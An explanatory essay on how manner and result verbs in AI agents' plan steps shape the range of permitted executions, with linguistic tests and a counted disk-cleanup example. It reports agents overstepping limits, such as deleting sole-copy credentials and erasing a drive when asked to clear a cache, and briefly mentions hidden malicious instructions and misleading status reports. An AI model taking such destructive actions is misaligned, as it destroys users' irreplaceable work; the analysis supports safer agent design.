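# Manner verbs and result verbs in AI plans, and how much each leaves to the executor

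## Verbs that name a result and verbs that name a method

Many action verbs either specify a change in the world and leave open how someone brings it about, or specify a way of acting and leave open what results. Singh, Gusain and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Tool for Measuring Manner and Result Verbs*, illustrate the difference with "Anna cleared the snow" and "Anna shoveled the snow."

If Anna cleared the snow, the snow is gone, but she may have used a shovel or a snowblower, or melted it. If Anna shoveled the snow, she moved it with a shovel, but she may have given up after ten minutes. Most listeners would picture a clear path in both cases, because people generally shovel in order to clear, but that result is not part of the meaning of "shovel". Linguists use the word *entailment* for what must be true if a sentence is true, so "Anna cleared the snow" entails that the snow is gone,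 and "Anna shoveled the snow" does not.

A *result verb* specifies what change comes about but not the method, while a *manner verb* specifies how someone acts but not the outcome. In *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution*, the linguists Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008) class "clean", "empty", "fill" and "remove" as result verbs and "shovel", "sweep", "hit" and "pound" as manner verbs. They point out that a person can truthfully say they just wiped a table that is still sticky. They also accept that someone may have cleaned a dress by soaking it in hot water, pouring bleach over it or saying "abracadabra". Bleach would clean many dresses but also ruin them.

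The distinction began as a point about grammar. Its standard statement is *Reflections on Manner/Result Complementarity* (2010). Singh and colleagues want to use it in research on how young children learn verbs. It matters for AI because AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, often work from written plans, and most lines of a plan are built around a verb.

A *plan step* is one instruction in such a plan. The *executor* is the person, program or AI agent that carries out the step. The *target* is the object the step is meant to act on, such as the front steps in "shovel the front steps".

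### From a written step to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how that text leads to action. The programmer gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command, and the format for requesting each one. When the model outputs a request in that format, code outside the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the result to produce its next request, and the cycle repeats until it stops requesting tools. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs on the same kind of loop.

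Suppose the step is "delete the files in /tmp/build", where /tmp is the directory many computers use for temporary files. The agent might first request a list of the directory's contents, and the code runs the request and returns forty file names. The agent then requests a delete command with the path filled in. The code runs it, and either the files disappear or an error message comes back. After an error, the agent has to try something else, ask, or stop, and the step doesn't specify which.

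Nothing in this loop ties the word "delete" to one particular command. The model has to make the connection each time, from the step, the surrounding conversation and its training. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system for carrying out plans written in ordinary language, which makes several choices between reading a step and acting on it. For a step with no special label, one call to a language model judges whether any available tool could do the job. If none could, another call picks between writing a Python program and having the model produce the answer directly. If a tool does fit, the system still has to select it and compose the request. The label's purpose is to specify in advance that a tool must do the work.

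Executors also differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a range. At one end, a simple loop calls a ready-made function for each step of the plan. Further along, a small model matches each step to a tool and fills in the details. At the far end, the executor is a full agent that takes a single step as an objective and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

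An *execution* is one course of action an executor could take to carry out a step. The *latitude* of a step is the set of executions that satisfy its wording. The latitude of "clear the snow" includes shoveling, blowing and melting it. The latitude of "shovel the snow" includes a thorough job, a half-hearted one, and one that leaves all the snow on the neighbor's doorstep. Latitude depends only on the wording, so it is the same for every executor. A ready-made function may be capable of only one of the hundreds of executions that fit the wording, while a capable agent can carry out many more, including some that the writer of the step never thought of.

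### One model writes, a person approves, another model acts

Often one party writes a step, a second approves it and a third carries it out. In plan mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review every edit, or send it back for more work. Codex also has a plan mode, and *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes the same sequence for Google's command-line agent.

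The executor receives the plan as prose. For *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's implementation and found that the plan is a text file with no structure beyond its words. When planning ends, the agent reads the file from disk and starts working from it. Anthropic also offers a setting that lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving the plan. The agent then keeps the plan but loses the discussion behind it, so a remark like "obviously leave my notes alone" reaches the executor only if the plan includes it.

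The planner and the executor can also be different models. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists an "opusplan" option, which uses the company's Opus model to plan and switches to Sonnet, the model it recommends for daily coding, to execute. One reason to split the work is cost. Del Rosario and colleagues note that a system can call its expensive planning model perhaps once per task and give the individual steps, one at a time, to smaller, cheaper models.

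Security is another reason for the planner to fix the sequence of steps before the agent reads any web page or email, because a malicious instruction hidden in that material then cannot add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues also describe an optional verifier, a person or a second model, that inspects the plan before anything runs.

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for this kind of separation as a general approach to AI safety. In his open agency model, some systems propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and others carry them out. The plans have to exist outside any one system, in a form that the next system can interpret as actions. Drexler expects that people will often be able to read them too, and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

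A plan's wording matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, recommends revising a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement it from the text alone. The team then stores the approved plan with the code, records who approved it, and later checks the finished change against it.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a chemistry instrument. Before a campaign starts, the operator sees a card listing the sample wells the agent may use, the objective, the injection budget and the method. The operator clicks "Approve" once, and the agent then runs the campaign without further human sign-off. The software checks every submission against what the operator approved.

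A person who approves a plan therefore approves its wording, not the specific commands that will be run. Someone who agrees to "clean up the workspace" has, on the record, agreed to every execution that fits those words, but has probably pictured only one or two of them. Other safeguards may still block some of these. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model reviews many actions before they run and can block them. But such safeguards check actions one at a time, while the plan is where a person consents to the task as a whole.

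### Two ways to write the same step

A coding agent's plan might include the step "clean up the workspace", meaning the directory that holds the project. An executor could remove the leftovers of the last build, sort loose files into folders, or run "git clean" with options that delete every file the version-control program Git does not yet track, including a draft somebody wrote that morning. Each would leave the workspace tidier, but the last may destroy work that nobody can recover. Anthropic has Claude Code's auto mode block that command by default, on the presumption that it would discard uncommitted changes.

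A *harmful execution* satisfies the wording of a step but does damage that the person giving the instruction would not accept. The term excludes cases in which the executor ignores or misreads the step.

If the step is instead "delete the files in /tmp/build", the executor has little left to decide, except perhaps which command to use and whether files in subfolders count. The morning's draft is safe unless it is stored in /tmp/build. Comparisons like this one can make result verbs seem riskier, because they leave the method open and some methods do damage, while a plan that names the method rules out the others. On this view, the author of a plan should write "shovel" rather than "clear" wherever possible.

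A method can also do damage if the executor follows it without regard to its purpose. Perhaps /tmp/build on this machine holds the only copy of a colleague's overnight results, or another program is still writing there. An executor that deletes the files has done what the step required. An executor working toward a tidy project directory might have noticed that /tmp/build was not in the way and left it alone. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that agents that plan before acting may either depart from their plans or faithfully carry out plans that suit the situation badly. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block deletions even in /tmp when they select files by wildcard pattern or age rather than by a specific path.

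The two wordings also differ in their targets. The second names a precise target, "/tmp/build", instead of the vague "the workspace", so some of its safety, possibly most of it, may come from the target rather than the verb. "Delete" is also not a manner verb in the linguists' sense. Levin and Rappaport Hovav class "remove" as a result verb, and "delete" seems closely related, since a deleted file is gone. It names a method only in relation to the larger aim of a clean workspace. A closer counterpart to "shovel" would be "run the cleanup script", which specifies a procedure but not the state of the directory afterwards. Even "clean" is not always a result verb, because people also use it for the activity of housecleaning, whatever the outcome.

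Suppose two steps in a plan that an AI system writes or carries out differ only in that one uses a result verb and the other a manner verb. Which leaves more room for harmful executions? A related practical question is whether a step should name both an outcome and a permitted method, as in "clear the build leftovers by running the cleanup script", and if so, what the executor should do when the method fails.

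Linguistic tests can establish what a verb guarantees and what it leaves open, but they concern the meaning of sentences, so they cannot predict what a machine will do when it reads one. For a small, fully described world, a modeler can list every execution that fits each wording and count the harmful ones. The result holds only for that world and depends on which actions and harms the modeler included.

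Tests of language models and robots can show whether machines interpret the two kinds of verb as people do, but a system that interprets a verb correctly may still choose a bad way to act on it. Experiments in which researchers change an agent's instructions and observe its behavior come closest to showing cause and effect. No published experiment seems to change only the class of the verb, however, so this evidence is indirect and comes from related changes, such as a vaguer target or an added prohibition. People who write procedures for other people, and more recently for AI models, have often had to decide how much to prescribe. Their practice is also evidence, but human workers bring common sense and a fear of consequences to the job, and it is uncertain how much of that carries over to an AI executor.

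## What linguistic tests show about the two kinds of verb

### From "hit" and "break" to a general claim

The distinction between manner and result verbs grew out of Fillmore's (1970) comparison of "hit" and "break" in *The grammar of 'hitting' and 'breaking'*. Both verbs fit the sentence "The boy ___ the window with a ball", but English speakers say "the window broke" and not "the window hit", and "I hit him on the leg" but not "I broke him on the leg". Levin (2008), in a talk called *The Root*, traces these differences to what the verbs mean. "Break" describes a change in the state of a thing, while "hit" describes contact with its surface. "Shatter", "bend" and "crack" behave like "break", and "slap", "strike" and "bump" behave like "hit".

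Both kinds of verb can describe the same event. If a vandal throws a rock at a store window and breaks it, Levin notes, a witness could truthfully say either that the vandal broke the window or that the vandal hit it.

In *Wiping the slate clean*, Levin and Rappaport Hovav (1991) use grammar to divide verbs of removal, the kind that cleanup steps rely on, into three subclasses. In a later talk, Levin finds the manner/result split in many families of verbs. It separates "shovel" from "empty" among verbs of removal, and also "pour" from "fill", "shake" from "combine", and "stab" from "kill", with the manner verb first in each pair. Among verbs of motion, "jog" gives a way of moving but no direction, while "ascend" gives only a direction.

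Levin and Rappaport Hovav drew a stronger claim from such pairs, that a verb can encode a manner or a result but never both. They call this manner/result complementarity. They count a meaning as encoded only if the verb entails it in every use.

*Reflections on Manner/Result Complementarity* defines a result as a change along a scale, which is an ordered set of values on one dimension, such as temperature or height. Warming soup, for example, moves it up the temperature scale. Some scales have only two values, such as alive and dead. The paper defines a manner as a change that no single scale captures. Jogging involves many arm and leg movements that add up to no overall change in any one respect, and the jogger may finish in the starting position.

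A change along a scale can be very small. "I warmed the soup" means that the soup is warmer than it was, though it may still be lukewarm. Levin (2009), in *Lexical Semantics of Verbs V*, contrasts saying that an icicle lengthened, which sets no endpoint, with saying that it lengthened two inches, which does. Plan steps differ in the same way. An executor can satisfy "reduce memory use" by saving one byte, but must reach the stated figure to satisfy "reduce memory use to two gigabytes".

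Levin and Rappaport Hovav explain the one-or-the-other rule with a simple notation. Each verb combines a general pattern, which it shares with many others, and one specific piece of meaning, which linguists call the *root*. Slightly simplified, the two patterns are:

- Manner verb: x ACTS in manner M
- Result verb: (x ACTS) CAUSES (y BECOMES S)

For "sweep", the root fills slot M with a sweeping motion, and the pattern contains no effect on the floor. For "empty", the root fills slot S with the state of being empty, and the pattern contains only the information that x acted somehow. Levin and Rappaport Hovav propose that a root can fill only one slot. This would rule out a verb that encodes both a manner and a result, because its root would have to fill both M and S.

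### Four tests

Linguists use test sentences because abstract definitions are hard to apply to an unfamiliar verb. The most direct test adds a denial of the outcome. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden, in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning* (2012), give "Shane just broke the vase, but it is not broken", which is a contradiction. The word "just" excludes the possibility that somebody has since glued the vase together. Saying that Shane just swept the floor but it still has crumbs on it is not a contradiction, although listeners would expect a clean floor. Because "broken" repeats the verb, they also use an ending that suits most result verbs, "but nothing is different about it". It contradicts "broke", "shattered" and "destroyed", but not "swept" or "wiped". *Verb Typologies Revisited* has a similar pair, in which rocks can hit a windshield without damaging it but cannot break it without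 damaging it.

A second test is to leave out the object. "All last night, Kim scrubbed" is good English, but "All last night, Kim broke" is not. The usual explanation is that a result verb describes a change in a particular thing, so the sentence has to name that thing. A plan writer who uses a result verb therefore has to name a target, though one as vague as "the workspace" satisfies the grammar.

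The third test makes the affected thing the subject. "The vase broke" is fine, but "the table wiped" is not, because wiping needs somebody to do it. Passing this test is good evidence that a verb is a result verb, but failing it proves little. "Clean" has a clear result use but still fails, and Levin and Rappaport Hovav suggest this is because things rarely become clean unless somebody works on them.

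The last test is to add a clause denying any action. "Jim ran, but didn't move a muscle" is a contradiction. "Jim destroyed his car, but didn't move a muscle" can be true, though it sounds contradictory at first, if he left the car on cinder blocks on a neighbor's lawn until it fell apart. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden give the similar example of a borrower who broke a DVD player by letting a disc spin until the rotor gave out. But someone who does nothing counts as the cause only if there is some expectation that they could or should have stepped in. A person who was near a tank while it drained, busy with something else, did not empty it.

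The last test shows that a result verb can let an executor complete a step in a plan by doing nothing. An agent given the step "empty the message queue" might let the unread messages expire. If the agent was responsible for the queue, it has arguably emptied it, and the messages are gone. By contrast, an executor cannot carry out "run the cleanup script" by waiting.

All four tests depend on judgments about sentences made by speakers, often the linguists themselves, their acquaintances and their reviewers, and these speakers don't always agree. One reviewer found it contradictory to say that Bob scrubbed a table and nothing is different about it, which would make "scrub" a result verb. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden judge it to be a manner verb. They also take "electrocute" to mean "kill", but many other speakers take it to mean "shock".

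### Verbs that seem to encode both

Beavers and Koontz-Garboden accept the two classes but argue for a third, verbs that encode both a manner and a result. They point out that the older tests could not have found it. If linguists identify manner verbs by checking whether the object can be omitted, a verb in the third class will look like a plain result verb, because encoding a result is enough to require an object. They therefore test for manner and result separately.

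"Guillotine" is a clear case of a verb that seems to encode both a manner and a result. "The peasants guillotined the queen, but nothing is different about her" is a contradiction, so the verb encodes a result. It also seems to encode a manner, because "the heavy wind guillotined the queen" sounds wrong even if the wind loosened the blade, whereas an earthquake can break a vase. "Drown" behaves similarly. A governor who sits through an execution by drowning and refuses to stop it may be responsible for the prisoner's death, but she has not drowned the prisoner.

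The cooking verb "sauté" fits the same pattern, since sautéed onions must have changed and the cook must have done something. If a faulty stove heats a pan of onions while John just watches, the onions may fry, but John has not sautéed them. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden add verbs such as "throw" and "toss", which entail both that an object left the thrower and that the thrower propelled it.

Levin and Rappaport Hovav reject these counterexamples because they think the argument confuses what the verbs encode with what listeners understand from context. In their view, some killing and cooking verbs encode only a manner, others encode only a result, and a few have two senses, one of each kind. *Manner and result* gives "clean" as an example of a verb with two senses. In its basic use, it entails that something became cleaner. It has a manner sense only when it doesn't entail that result, as when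 it refers to housecleaning.

Beavers and Koontz-Garboden answer both points. If listeners only inferred the result of guillotining, a speaker could cancel it, as with the swept floor, but nobody can. If "guillotine" had a manner-only sense like that of "clean", listeners could use it to read the sentence about the unchanged queen without contradiction, and they don't. *The Roots of Verbal Meaning* (2020) also considers Matthew Husband's proposal that "guillotine" asserts the manner and only presupposes the death. His evidence is that "No, he didn't die" is an odd answer to the question whether Louis XVI was guillotined. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden find the answer acceptable, and add that even on Husband's account one verb would still convey both manner and result.

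Their argument from cancellation seems the stronger one, at least for "guillotine", but it doesn't refute all of the original claim. If John hammers a bent sheet of metal flat again, the sheet must have been flat before, but nobody need have hammered it. If John drowns a zombie again, the zombie must have drowned before, and an earlier death by chainsaw isn't enough. (The example uses a zombie because zombies can die twice.) "Again" can apply to the result alone in "hammer flat", which has two roots, but not in "drown". Beavers and Koontz-Garboden conclude that each verb has just one root, as Levin and Rappaport Hovav say, but that a single root can contain both a manner and a result.

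The debate continues, and Mima (2025) surveys the rival accounts in *Various Explanations for Manner/Result Complementarity*. It matters to people who write plans because a few verbs may specify both the method and the outcome. "Shred", for a file, seems to require making the contents unreadable by overwriting them, since somebody who melts the disk has not shredded the file.

### How often the answer is clear

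The disputed verbs would matter little if they were rare, and Singh and colleagues provide some evidence on how often verbs are hard to classify. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label the verbs in 4,492 sentences, then used the labels to train a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to do the same. They trained one version on labels that GPT-4o produced with instructions about meaning, such as whether a change runs along a scale, and another on labels produced with instructions about sentence patterns, such as whether the object can be left out.

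Singh and colleagues tested both versions on 83 verbs that linguists had already classified, 77 verbs from young children's vocabularies, and 200 new sentences that an expert linguist labeled. The meaning version scored 94, 90 and 86 percent on these sets, for an average of 89.6 percent. The sentence-pattern version scored 94, 84 and 81 percent. Both did best on the 83 already classified verbs, which came from the papers that supplied the rules in the instructions.

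The expert's labels are more sobering than the accuracy figures, because the expert often could not decide even with written definitions. Of the 200 sentences, the expert marked 48 as result, 62 as manner, and 23 as describing a state instead of an event, like "love" in "she loves her dog". The expert marked the remaining 67, a third of the total, as "unsure". There was only one expert, so nobody knows whether a second would have been unsure about the same sentences. The researchers built the sentences to cover as many types of verb as possible, so the rate in ordinary text is probably not a third.

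Singh and colleagues also set aside verbs that may belong to both classes. Their instructions to GPT-4o classify "sauté" as a manner verb because "she sautéed chicken for him again" implies an earlier sautéing. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden use the same kind of sentence to argue that the roots of such verbs contain both a manner and a result. A tool like this could flag verbs in a draft plan for a person to review, but it would be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting steps automatically. Singh and colleagues did not test it on plans.

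### Eight verbs from plans

The table below applies the first three tests to eight verbs that often appear in plans. These judgments do not come from a published study, although linguists have classified "clean", "remove" and "scrub" in their everyday uses. Other speakers may disagree with some entries.

| Verb | Denying the result | Omitting the object | Affected thing as subject | Likely class | What stays open |
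|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | "I cleaned the directory, but it is as cluttered as before": contradictory | "I cleaned all morning": fine, of housework | "The directory cleaned": bad | Result, with a manner use | What counts as clutter, and where it goes |
| remove | "I removed the package, but it is still installed": contradictory | "I removed all morning": bad | "The package removed": bad | Result | Whether the thing still exists elsewhere |
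| fix | "I fixed the bug, but it still occurs": contradictory | "I fixed all morning": odd | "The bug fixed": bad | Result | Almost any change that stops the bug |
| delete | "I deleted the file, but it is still there": contradictory | "I deleted all morning": doubtful | "The file deleted": odd | Result | The command, and whether a copy survives |
| patch | "I patched the server, but it is still vulnerable": fine | "I patched all morning": acceptable | "The server patched": odd | Result, but a narrow one | Whether the patch solves the problem |
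| scrub | "I scrubbed the floor, but it is still dirty": fine | "I scrubbed all morning": fine | "The floor scrubbed": bad | Manner; less clear for data | Whether anything comes off, and what |
| restart | "I restarted the server, but it never came back up": acceptable to some | "I restarted all morning": odd | "The server restarted": fine | Result, with a looser use | An orderly shutdown or a pulled plug |
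| archive | "I archived the emails, but they are not in any archive": contradictory | "I archived all morning": acceptable | "The emails archived": odd | Result | Whether the originals stay where they were |

Seven of the eight verbs, including "delete", test as result verbs, at least in their main use. A user would say "I deleted the file, but it is still there" only to complain that the command failed. "Delete" also doesn't specify an action, so its subject can be a faulty software update, which couldn't be the subject of a manner verb such as "scrub". But "delete" guarantees less than it may appear to, because a file can vanish from its folder while a copy survives in the trash or a backup.

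"Archive" and "patch" come from nouns, and their results follow from patterns that Levin describes. A verb from the name of a container usually means to put something in that container, as with "bottle" and "garage". A verb from the name of a thing often means to provide something with that thing, as with "saddle" and "salt". To archive emails is to put them in an archive, and to patch a server is to give it a patch, which changes the server even if it makes it no safer. An executor that applies an irrelevant patch has satisfied "patch the server" but not "fix the vulnerability". Shutting the server down permanently might count as a fix, but it wouldn't be patching.

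The general form of the first test does not work well for "restart". A running server that restarts is running again afterwards, so one could truthfully say that nothing is different about it. In their 2020 book, Beavers and Koontz-Garboden discuss similar verbs like "circle", which entail movement along a path that may end where it began. "Restart" can also mean just issuing the restart command, so an executor could report that it restarted a server that is in fact down, and it would be hard to call the report false.

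The true manner verbs in plans tend to describe ways of looking or trying. The phrases "scan the logs", "poll the server" and "query the database" do not imply any change to their objects. For steps that change something, the nearest equivalent is usually a phrase with "run", such as "run the migration script". Planners wording a change therefore tend to choose between a broad result, such as "free up space", and a narrower one, such as "delete the old logs", and seldom between a pure manner verb and a pure result verb.

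### A means at one level and a result at another

"Delete" is a result verb, but it can feel like a method because "means" and "result" also describe a relation between two actions. English marks that relation with "by". Levin's lecture gives the example of someone cleaning a tub by wiping it with a sponge or by scrubbing it with steel wool. The phrase after "by" names the means, and the verb before it names the result.

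Means and results can form a chain. An agent might make room for a backup by freeing disk space, free the space by deleting old logs, and delete the logs by running a command. Deleting is the means of freeing space and also the result of running the command, though the verb "delete" has the same meaning in both links. A verb's meaning determines whether it encodes a result, but whether an action counts as a means depends on which other action it is compared with.

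Each move down the chain rules out some executions and gives up a guarantee. "Free up disk space" permits an agent to compress the logs, move them to another disk or delete somebody's photographs. "Delete the old logs" rules out all three, but no longer guarantees any space. On Unix-like systems, for instance, a deleted file keeps occupying the disk while a program has it open, so an agent can delete every old log and leave the disk as full as it was. The next instruction down, "run the deletion command", doesn't even guarantee that the logs are gone, since the command may fail.

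"Delete the old logs" and "free up disk space" both use result verbs, though deleting the logs is a means of freeing the space. If agents did less damage with the first wording, that would not show that manner verbs are safer than result verbs.

### Two ways to name both parts

A sentence can encode both a manner and a result, even if a single verb usually can't. English has two common ways to do this. In "Pat wiped the table clean", the verb gives the manner and an adjective gives the result. In "Pat cleaned the table by wiping it", the verb gives the result and a "by" phrase gives the manner. Both entail that Pat wiped the table and that it became clean. Some languages can combine manner and result in one word. In Lakhota, a language of the northern Great Plains, a stem meaning "shattered" combines with a prefix meaning "with the mouth" to form a verb for breaking something with the teeth.

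The first English form shows how little a manner verb restricts its outcome. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden note that Cinderella can scrub a table clean, shiny or bare, scrub the dirt off it, scrub her knees sore, or scrub her competitors out of business. Result verbs allow far fewer outcomes. One can break a stick in half, but one can't "dim a room empty", even if everybody leaves because the lights went down. The outcomes "scrub" allows include damage, so an executor that scrubs until the varnish comes off has still followed the instruction "scrub the table". "Scrub the table clean" requires a clean table but doesn't rule out removing the varnish.

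Software has few expressions like "wipe clean", so the "by" form suits plan steps better. The "by" form is easy to confuse with a third form, the purpose clause, which guarantees less. "Run the cleanup script to free up space" states a purpose that the script may not achieve, so it is consistent to say "I ran the script to free up space, but the disk is still full." An executor satisfies "Free up space by running the cleanup script" only if the script runs and frees up space.

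The "by" form probably doesn't exclude additional methods. A person who scrubbed a tub and also bleached it can fairly claim to have cleaned it by scrubbing, if the scrubbing removed most of the dirt. Listeners expect the stated method to be the only one, but a writer who wants to guarantee this needs to add "only". The form also doesn't specify whether to try another method or stop if the named one fails, as when the script runs and frees nothing.

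## Counting the executions each kind of verb allows

The latitude of a step is the set of executions it allows, so a modeler can compare two steps by comparing their sets, at least in a world small enough to list every execution.

### Two sets

An executor starts in some state of the world and performs a finite sequence of actions. That sequence is one execution, and it leads to a final state. The two kinds of step allow different sets of these sequences:

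- For a result step, the set R contains every execution that ends in a goal state, meaning a state that fits the result the verb names. The actions along the way don't matter.
- For a manner step, the set M contains every execution that consists only of the named kind of act. The final state doesn't matter.

The set of executions that "clear the snow" allows (R) includes melting it, which "shovel the snow" does not allow. The set that "shovel the snow" allows (M) includes a half-finished job with a shovel, which is not in R. Neither set contains the other, so neither class of verb is stricter in general.

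A third set, H, contains the harmful executions. The harmful executions that a result step allows are those in both R and H, written R ∩ H. Dividing their number by the size of R gives the harmful share. A change of wording may reduce the number of harmful executions but raise the harmful share, if it removes a larger proportion of the harmless executions than of the harmful ones.

These definitions simplify the verbs a little. R includes an execution in which the sun melts the snow while Anna does nothing, although "Anna cleared the snow" means that she caused the change. This mismatch cannot arise if only the executor can change anything. The definition of M adds an implicit "only" to each manner step.

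Both kinds of set are familiar in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to search for sequences of actions. In classical planning, the user describes a starting state and a goal state, and any sequence that leads from one to the other is a solution. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user supplies a task instead. Each task comes with methods for breaking it into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), the program then searches for a sequence that accomplishes the task rather than one that reaches a goal state. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) also describes the initial task as replacing the goal.

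An HTN task named "free-disk-space" may still behave as a manner step, because the name is only a label. If one of its methods deletes the cache, then deleting the cache accomplishes the task, however little space that frees. A language model that reads "free disk space" in a plan has no list of methods, so it has to work out the goal from the words and the context.

### A full disk

The example of an agent that frees disk space by destroying something valuable is more than thirty years old. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot told to bring disk use below 90 percent. It succeeded by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

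A disk holds five directories: a cache (12 GB), old logs (8 GB), temporary files (5 GB), the only backup of a database (30 GB) and files that customers have uploaded (25 GB). Somebody needs 20 GB of space, and the executor can only delete whole directories. Each directory is either kept or deleted, which gives 2⁵ = 32 choices, including deleting nothing. The order of deletion doesn't matter, so each choice counts as one execution. A choice is harmful if it deletes the backup or the uploads.

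Of the 32 choices, 24 delete the backup, the uploads or both, and each of those frees at least 25 GB. Only two of the other eight free enough space. Deleting the cache and the logs frees exactly 20 GB, and deleting the temporary files as well frees 25 GB. "Free 20 GB" therefore allows 26 choices, 24 of which are harmful.

| Step | Choices allowed | Harmful choices | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
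| Free 20 GB | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| Delete directories | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| Delete the cache | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete the backup | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Free 20 GB by deleting only the cache, logs or temporary files | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Free 30 GB | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Free 30 GB by deleting only the cache, logs or temporary files | 0 | 0 | none to count |

The table treats deletion as the named kind of act, but "delete" is itself a result verb, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about manner and result verbs.

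"Free 20 GB" and "delete directories" allow the same 24 harmful choices. "Free 20 GB" has a higher harmful share only because it excludes five harmless choices that free too little space, such as deleting the temporary files alone. Allowing those five would lower the share without making the instruction safer.

The target matters more in this table than the verb. "Delete directories", "delete the cache" and "delete the backup" share a verb, but their harmful shares are 77, 0 and 100 percent. "Empty the cache directory" uses a result verb with a target as precise as the one in "delete the cache", and it also allows only one choice, which is harmless. However, "delete the cache" frees only 12 GB when somebody needs 20. Researchers have measured how vaguer targets affect real agents, and their experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect than a table about five invented directories.

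### Options are not probabilities

A harmful share of 92 percent doesn't mean that an executor will do harm 92 percent of the time, because executors don't choose at random. A careful one might pick the cache and the logs every time and never any of the other 24 choices.

An executor that prefers the fewest deletions would do harm every time, because only deleting the backup or the uploads frees 20 GB in one step, and the harmless choices take at least two. It would do this harm to save as little as one deletion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that agents trained to maximize a numerical reward may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task, if the reward covers only one aspect of the environment and the disruption falls elsewhere.

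Real agents also interpret the same words differently. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Each agent kept a different set of files, and three of the four destroyed the credentials.

Qu and colleagues judge an action against the set of actions that the request authorizes "explicitly or implicitly". This set is narrower than latitude. Deleting the credentials arguably fits the words "tidy up", but the user never authorized it. In their account, a cautious agent would delete only the trash and ask about the rest.

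The count leaves out damage an agent does by departing from a step's wording. "Delete the cache" allows one harmless choice, but in TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, a developer says that the agent erased a whole drive after being asked to clear a project's cache. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 76 of them the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. The reports come from people who chose to post them, so they don't show how common such failures are.

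### Naming both the result and the method

A paired step names both a result and a manner that the plan expressly permits. Its latitude is R ∩ M, the executions that use only that manner and reach the result. For example, "Free 20 GB by deleting only the cache, logs or temporary files" allows two executions, both harmless.

A step that pairs a manner with a result allows only executions that satisfy both, so it can't allow more harmful executions than the result alone or the manner alone. However, the share of allowed executions that are harmful can be higher. If the permitted method is "deleting only the backup or the uploads", three choices free 20 GB, and all three are harmful.

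The same thing can happen with a method that looks reasonable. Suppose the executor can also move a directory to a second disk with plenty of room, and that moving does no harm. (On a real server it might, if a program expects to find the uploads in their old place.) Each directory can now be kept, moved or deleted, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Fifteen free less than 20 GB, so "free 20 GB" allows the other 228. Of these, 135 delete the backup or the uploads, so the harmful share is 59 percent, down from 92.

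If the step also names a method, as in "free 20 GB by deleting directories only", it again allows 26 choices, of which 24 are harmful. Naming the method cuts the number of harmful choices from 135 to 24 but raises their share from 59 to 92 percent, because it rules out the safer alternative to deletion.

Which measure matters more depends on the executor. The share matters for one that chooses blindly. A careful executor needs only one harmless choice that it can find, and it has 93 under the result verb and two under the pair. Compressing files would add more options. The best argument for result verbs is that they leave room for safer methods the writer didn't think of, though this assumes that the executor looks for them.

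A strict method can also exclude precautions. Weld and Etzioni's robot could have made deletion safe by copying the documents to tape first. A step that says "by deleting only" rules out the copy if the executor takes it literally.

At 30 GB, the pair fails differently. The cache, logs and temporary files total only 25 GB, so in the world without a second disk the paired step allows no choices. "Free 30 GB" still allows 23 choices there, all of them harmful. Allowing none is better if the executor then stops, but the paired step doesn't include an instruction to stop.

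### Trying again until the goal is met

An executor can complete a manner step without achieving anything, but a result step isn't finished until the result holds. Researchers who design agent programming languages have studied this difference in detail. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, call a goal declarative if it describes a state of the world, and procedural if it is a set of procedures to run. This distinction parallels the one between R and M, and Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, accordingly describe HTN tasks as procedural goals.

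Most agent platforms of the time used procedural goals because these spared the agent lengthy deliberation in fast-changing surroundings. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) similarly observed in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that agent frameworks had focused on plans, or "goals-to-do", instead of the end goal. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an agent that has only procedures can't check whether it has reached its goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether one goal interferes with another.

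They propose a construct that combines the two, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans in P, and fail if f becomes true". It works as follows:

1. If s or f already holds, the agent does nothing.
2. Otherwise it runs a plan from P and stops as soon as s or f becomes true.
3. If the plan finishes and neither holds, the agent starts again from the state it is now in.

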